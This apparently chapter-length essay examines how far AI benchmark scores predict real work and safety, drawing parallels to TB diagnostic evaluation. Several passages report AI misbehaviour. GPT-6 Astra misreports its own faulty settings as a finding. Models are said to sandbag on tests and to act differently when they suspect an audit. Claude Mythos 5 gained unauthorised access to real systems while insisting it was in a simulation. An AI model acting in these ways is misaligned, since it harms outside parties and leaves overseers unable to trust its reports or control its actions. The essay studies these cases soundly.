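OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked the problems again after progress slowed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. One set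 of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not specify.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

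Scores were also inflated, because the problems and their solutions are public and some were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or official fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

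Both faults have counterparts in TB research. A reference standard that misses TB cases, like an overly strict test, counts some right answers as errors. WHO's expert panel guarded against the other fault by accepting only evaluations on X-rays that developers could not have used.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it retracted the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably too easy. Reviewers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

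But broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least 27 came from sound tasks. OpenAI had also found fewer signs of memorised answers in this benchmark than in the older one. Models had probably become much better at this kind of problem, even though the score was unreliable.

These cases may not be unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

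### Whether AI made developers faster

Even a perfect coding benchmark would measure work only up to the point where the tests pass, but developers also have to decide what to build, explain it to the AI, read the result and maintain it for years. The best evidence on whether AI saves them time comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so they must have misjudged when it would help. Dubach (2026) notes that they believed it had made them 20%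 faster.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were in wide use.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

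METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

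Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would cut 30 of those hours by 80% and the other 70 by 5%, saving 27.5 hours in total. If the developer leaves out the tasks AI speeds up most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

A reanalysis of the same data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest of the 57 estimates for individual developers was 25%, but it is probably high partly because of luck.

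METR is considering other designs, such as shorter experiments with better pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers could then no longer hold back only the tasks that suit AI, but more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise for the same number of developers. The XPEL-TB trial lost precision in a similar way by randomising 20 health centres instead of individual patients.

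While the second trial was running, the best models solved 75% to 81% of SWE-bench Verified. An employer could not have told from that score whether to expect a time saving of 18%, 4% or nothing. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work of making software, and Dubach estimates that part at 25–35%. If it is 30%, doubling the speed of coding saves 15% of the total time, and instant coding would save only 30%. That limit matters less if agents also take over testing and review.

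### Models that tie on an index but not at work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own routine work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the requirements an employee's work has to meet. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

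A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow.

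The test included 11 tasks. Epoch removed a simpler one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt and the institute now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test hard, but it also excludes work that AI already does from the average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

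Part of the reason may be that one number hides different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, separates the index by subject for the previous generation of models:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

The 17-point gap is weak evidence that the index has poor predictive validity in general. With so few tasks, large differences on three or four could produce the whole gap. Comparing two models at the top of an index is also the hardest test of it. In the 2021 Vietnamese comparison of CAD products, AUC easily separated the three best products from the weakest but could not rank those three. Similarly, an index that can't separate two models from late 2026 may still separate either of them from a model released three years earlier.

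The ranking also depends on which kinds of work the test includes, so a research institute and a law firm could reasonably choose different models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing poorly at software engineering.

How much a partly reliable model is worth depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a person needs $h$ hours to do a task alone and $c$ hours to check the AI's attempt, and a share $a$ of attempts are acceptable. If the person has to redo the rest from scratch, the average time with AI is $c + (1 - a)h$, so AI saves time when

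$$a > \frac{c}{h}$$

For a ten-hour task that takes two hours to check, AI saves time if more than 20% of its attempts are acceptable. If checking takes nine hours, more than 90% must be acceptable. This assumes that checking catches every mistake, but a hurried reader could easily have missed GPT-6 Astra's error and published a false finding.

### Scientists' time and the next bottleneck

Saving time on one task may not speed up the work as a whole. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the UK and the US, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

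In the TB project in Ogun State, Nigeria, screening referred more people than the project's machines could test. A laboratory can have the same problem with hypotheses. Suppose it can test ten a month, and AI raises the number it produces from ten to twenty. It still tests ten, and its backlog grows by ten a month. It gains only if it can tell which ten are the most promising. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* similarly argues that if reasoning becomes abundant, choosing among ideas and getting physical evidence for them become the harder constraints.

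AI may have helped even if the backlog is growing, because a scientist who picks the best ten of 20 ideas may well have better ones than a scientist who had only ten. But a growing backlog does mean that hours saved are a poor measure of discoveries made. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory.

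The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and the developers in the first METR trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI to scientists. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much research the same people would have done without AI.

Usage records don't rely on people's memory, though they too come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used the model most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half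 of the average scientist's scientific messages. If the slowest part of a project is an experiment, faster reading and writing will produce the result only a little sooner.

### What 28 failures can show

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that benchmarks and usefulness come apart systematically. They collected 28 cases from education, software, health care and law in which a system did well on some measure but fell short in use. They describe three main causes:

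- **Proxy displacement:** a convenient measure replaces the real goal. One algorithm predicted patients' health-care costs, and health systems used it to decide who needed extra care. At the same score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
- **Temporal collapse:** the measurement ends too early. Some mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms within two or three weeks, but the evidence for lasting benefit is weak.
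- **Distributional concealment:** a good average hides failures in some groups or places. Software that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned to recognise features such as the scanner or the hospital, and it failed on images from elsewhere.

The first cause is a lack of construct validity, and the other two are common reasons for poor predictive validity. The cases are convincing examples of how a good score can mislead.

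The 28 cases can't show how often this happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases that had gone wrong. They could come from 40 deployments or from 40,000. For the same reason, nobody could estimate Xpert's sensitivity from a list of patients it had missed. To find the failure rate, researchers would have to list deployments, such as every hospital purchase of a certain kind of tool in one year, before knowing how they would turn out, and then compare the tools' earlier scores with the results.

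Some of the cases are also weak. Several involve no generative AI, including heart monitors in intensive care and COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Mondal and Bhardwaj infer from older memory experiments that AI-written study notes would harm learning. The review they cite on tutoring software found gains comparable to those from human tutors, but they complain that few studies tested whether the learning carried over to new problems. The paper also gives the number of cases as 25 in one place and 24 in another.

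Their proposed remedy is to measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ is a set of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember, taken at a stated time and reported separately for each group of users. For $C_{\text{before}}$, evaluators can use either the person's ability before they had the tool or their ability without it at the same later date.

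The first option is risky because a junior developer improves over a year with or without AI, so the formula would count ordinary learning as an effect of the AI. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of screening in the ACT3 trial in the same way. A randomised comparison group would solve the problem for developers too.

The definition also suits assistants better than agents. If an agent writes a whole program, the customer mostly cares whether the program works, and may gain no new ability.

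Mondal and Bhardwaj expect the objection that such studies cost too much, and reply that the harm in their cases far exceeds the cost of testing. But a company deciding whether to test has to multiply the possible harm by the chance of failure, which can't be estimated from the 28 cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj also suggest cutting costs by using a language model to simulate users, such as a junior developer working to a deadline. They concede that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system it tests, and would allow its use only after checking it against data from real deployments.

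They still consider benchmarks useful for tracking progress and for quick comparisons when little is at stake. For systems with serious consequences, they call a good score "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of utility, much as Fryback and Thornbury said of accuracy in medical imaging.

### Where scores and results rose together

Some of the largest gains in benchmark scores have come with comparable results outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every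 step.

Software has similar examples. Few people who saw only the 2025 METR result would have predicted that one engineer supervising Claude could move a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, as Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes.

These examples were selected because they succeeded, just as the 28 cases were selected because they failed. This seriously limits the software evidence, because nobody has counted the rewrites that teams started and abandoned. It matters less in mathematics, where a proof is worth the same whether the model succeeded on its first problem or its thousandth, and failed attempts use only computing time.

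Mathematics changed first partly because its results are easy to check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes this argument for formal fields in general, where languages such as Lean have made results much easier to validate. In these fields, $c$ in the formula above is close to zero, so a model can save time even if 99% of its attempts fail. A rewrite of an existing program is also easier to check than most software, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Laboratory science has no such shortcut, nor does a TB programme, which has to wait for the sputum result.

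Mathematical benchmarks also resemble the work they are supposed to predict. Much of what a mathematician wants from a model is to solve hard problems with checkable answers, so there are few later steps where the benefit could be lost.

This success may not carry over to other kinds of work. People who excel at mathematics can usually also manage simple practical reasoning, so an exam in one subject is some evidence of their ability in others. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the abilities of AI as "jagged". For example, systems that could solve research-level problems have also claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Newer models rarely make this mistake, but their abilities are still uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it also mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery about other AI models.

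## What benchmarks can and cannot show about safety

Developers and governments also use benchmarks to judge whether an AI system is safe. People may cite a score to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system cannot do a dangerous thing | It fails at an easier version of the task, even when testers try hard to get its best performance |
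| It will not do the dangerous thing | It behaves well in situations like those it will meet in use, including when someone pushes it to misbehave |
| Its use causes little harm | Counts of harm in real use, compared with what would have happened without it |

A low score on a capability benchmark can support the claim that a system cannot do something. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses won't be much help to someone trying to make one. Fryback and Thornbury applied the same logic to medical scans. A high score does not support the claim that the model would help such a person, or that its help would make a difference.

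Even a low score may understate what a model can do. Testers may have used the model badly, or later users may have better tools. Models can also deliberately underperform on a test. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found models that could do this when told to.

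### A virology benchmark and a laboratory trial

For several years, until early 2025, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, which helped companies rule out some dangers. OpenAI's o3 then outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post on METR's website by a researcher who worked on the trial described below.

The 94% is a percentile rank among experts, not the share of questions answered correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives the experts' accuracy as 21.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test questions that don't need images, so a model could beat most experts and still get many answers wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the report describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from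 start to finish.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. (They are a different group from the Hong and colleagues who tested models on Epoch AI's work.) They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

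The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. There were five tasks, which together resemble the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence:

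1. measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
2. growing human cells
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a virus, in this case a harmless type used in gene therapy
5. measuring an amount of RNA

Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed tasks 2 to 4.

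| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with language models than with the internet alone, but the risk ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with models could be between about 1.6% and 17%, so the trial can't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate.

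It was inconclusive for much the same reason as PROSPECT, the trial of TB screening software in Malawi: the outcome was much rarer than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results suggest modest help. People with language models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing the results. It also assumes that help with one task is evidence of help with the others, which is questionable because the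 clearest gain came in growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks.

There are several plausible reasons the benchmark result didn't carry over. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions in technical language, but a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. This was also hard for the people who consulted chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

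Some of the skill may also be hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. However, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, so they may have missed help the models could have given. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence about whether the models help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

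### Two ways to misread these results

A high benchmark score does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model that outscores nearly all virologists on written questions did not give beginners the skills of virologists. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. Only 4 of the 77 participants with models succeeded, which makes a true rate of 27% very unlikely. The post on METR's website reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which seems reasonable.

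The trial does not prove that current models are safe. It did not rule out that even the mid-2025 models gave some help, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Users will also improve. An expert interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such studies measure how well people use AI now, while safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it after a few more years of practice.

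The trial could also have overstated what a beginner could do outside it, because participants got a working laboratory, supplies and a simplified DNA task, and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case.

Inconclusive results also have different implications for benefits and harms. A health ministry can reasonably wait for better evidence before buying a medical test that a trial hasn't shown to help, but a model that a trial hasn't shown to be harmless could still cause harm. Suppose 1,000 beginners tried the core tasks under the trial's conditions, and models raised the success rate by the estimated factor of 1.42. About 28 more would succeed, in addition to the 66 who would have succeeded anyway. That increase would be disappointing for a teaching tool, but worrying if even a few of the 28 wanted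 to make a dangerous virus.

Developers no longer claim that their best models can't help at all with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for these weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, as having reached the lower threshold, so for known weapons it has to rely on its models refusing to help and on safeguards that block dangerous requests. In November 2026 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that rating but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

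### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Many benchmarks are meant to measure how safely a model behaves rather than what it can do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these benchmarks measure something different from capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

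| Benchmark | What earns a higher safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user favours | −67% |
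| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". This would be misleading because, as the last row shows, the same larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons.

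ETHICS and the sycophancy test differ partly because ETHICS measures knowledge and the sycophancy test measures behaviour. A model that can identify the right thing to do won't necessarily do it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether a benchmark tracks capability, because intuition was a poor guide to which ones did.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, that may be a real gain in safety, though it would probably have come without any special safety work. The models in the study ranged from very small to some of the largest openly available at the time, and nearly any test that requires understanding the question will correlate with capability across that range. The correlations might be much weaker among the few leading models a customer is choosing between.

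Later studies with newer models also found that safety benchmarks often disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. A shared scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, especially when another language model did the grading.

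They also confirmed that scores on some safety benchmarks correlate with capability. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

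"Safety" may cover several separate things, so even well-made benchmarks could agree only weakly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured three different abilities, one of which was strictness in refusing requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, a trade-off like the one in choosing a CAD threshold. TruthfulQA scores were almost unrelated to this strictness.

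Measuring safety with a single number can therefore be very misleading, particularly for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, because the scoring rule gives little credit for correctly identifying safe records.

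Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models. It is a small model that answered only 30% of a set of hard science questions correctly, when guessing would have got about 25%. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so some of Llama's apparent safety may have been incompetence. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on the science questions and far worse on AgentHarm. But a developer couldn't tell from the score alone whether a more capable model that was equally likely to refuse harmful requests would be just as safe.

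### When models suspect a test

Software that reads X-rays gives the same image the same score in a study as in a clinic, but language models can react to signs of being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

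A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity during the company's safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique, reports that they found evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The critique's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The 43% therefore isn't the share of audits that gave the wrong answer.

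A safety test may be too reassuring if the model suspects an audit and behaves unusually well. It could also be too alarming if the model does something harmful because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody real will suffer.

In 2026 several models took harmful actions on real systems during tests that were meant to be simulated. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had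 interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task.

AISI had a separate incident with the same model and describes the incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) as one of several across the sector. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated it in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model that too readily treats situations as simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

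These incidents don't show that such behaviour is common. The models had been told to hack something and lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But its audits before release had not revealed problems this severe. None of its earlier hacking exercises had given a model both mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and a task with no permitted solution. Some tests of X-ray software have a similar gap, because they include healthy people but nobody with pneumonia.

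When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. If they merely recognise the test, the lower rate is weak evidence of how they would behave in use.

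### How much testing a rare harm requires

Even if a model behaved exactly the same in tests and in use, ordinary benchmarks would be too small to rule out rare harms. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution to

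$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. This is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In a million uses, it allows up to 300 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that failures occur in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

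A test of ordinary size can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a set of 10,000 runs would contain no incident about 81% of the time. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, so even a large test can undercount failures if the results aren't searched thoroughly.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. One of the four incidents consisted of four runs of the same exercise, and the model attacked the same target in every run. If 10,000 tests are 100 situations, each repeated 100 times with the same result, they provide as much information as 100 tests. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

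The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of use that occurs once in 1,000 uses, and the model fails in 10% of those cases. It will fail 100 times in a million uses, however many tests of the usual kind it passes. This is a realistic concern because 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cover only risks that researchers had already identified and defined.

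Even an accurate average can be misleading about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so they will probably need fewer attempts.

A failure rate in tests isn't a rate of harm either. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed report a simple pass rate, which ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to the figures they give for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. (For the last two rows, the paper prints results that don't match its own formula.)

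| Type of request | Refused in tests | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as requests about self-harm, but in real use it would fail about 800 times as often, with 9,010 responses about sex and 11 about self-harm. The 11 responses about self-harm might still do more damage than the 9,010 about sex. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and those grade only the model's output. Finding out whether anyone came to harm would mean following up the people who received the responses.

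## What evidence to require before and after deployment

Agencies that decide whether health services should pay for a test agree that accuracy alone doesn't establish benefit. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of their methods, reports that they also want evidence that results change patients' care and that the change improves health. A randomised trial is the most direct way to get this evidence, but *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) notes that such trials are rare. Health services can't wait for a trial of every test, so they need a way to tell which tests can be adopted without one.

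### When accuracy is enough

In the epidemiologist Bossuyt's summary, Lord, Irwig and Simes proposed in 2006 that accuracy studies are enough if the new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific. Earlier trials have shown that treatment helps the people the old test finds, so if the new test finds the same kind of people, treatment should help them too.

The extra cases that a more sensitive test finds may be milder. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues) gives the example of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, which detect milder cases than an older type of scan does. The drugs for clots can cause serious bleeding, so a person with a tiny clot may be better off undiagnosed.

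*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) sets two conditions for applying old treatment trials to extra cases. The extra patients must face a high enough risk without treatment, and treatment must reduce that risk by a similar proportion in mild and severe disease. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death but kills 2 in 100 people who take it. It would prevent ten deaths and cause two per 100 patients with a 20% risk, but prevent one and cause two per 100 patients with a 2% risk.

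The evidence to require for CAD depends on what it replaces. When the software replaces a human reader, the X-ray, the sputum test and the drugs stay the same, so accuracy evidence is nearly enough, provided that the software finds mostly the same people. Equal sensitivity doesn't guarantee this. If 100 people have TB and the reader and the software each find 80, they could disagree about as many as 40 of them. Researchers can check by having both read the same X-rays and comparing the people each misses. They also need to check what happens to the other diseases a radiologist would have noticed, and whether staff follow the software's scores.

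CAD that brings X-ray screening to a district with no reader is different, because everyone it finds is an extra case compared with no screening. Many of these people feel well. Nobody knows how many would have reached a clinic in time anyway, and accuracy doesn't measure this.

Such a programme may not need a trial that measures deaths. *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation* (Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt, 2009) suggests sketching the ideal trial on paper, marking each step at which the two groups would differ, and looking for existing evidence on each difference. For CAD screening, the ACT3 trial in Viet Nam already showed that finding and treating TB in people who hadn't sought care can reduce TB in a community. A programme can reasonably rely on that result if it screens as many people as ACT3 did, as often, and finds a similar share of the cases,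 but not if it visits each village only once.

### Why a correlated measure can mislead

Most trials of CAD have the resources to count treatment starts but not deaths, so they use a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines such an endpoint as a stand-in for the outcomes that matter to patients, such as how well they feel or how long they live. Estimates of the share of trials that use one as the main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition.

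Relying on surrogate outcomes has sometimes badly misled doctors. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended but increased deaths. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* discusses rosiglitazone, which regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Later studies linked it to more hospital admissions for heart failure. The same article reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimated benefits by more than 40%.

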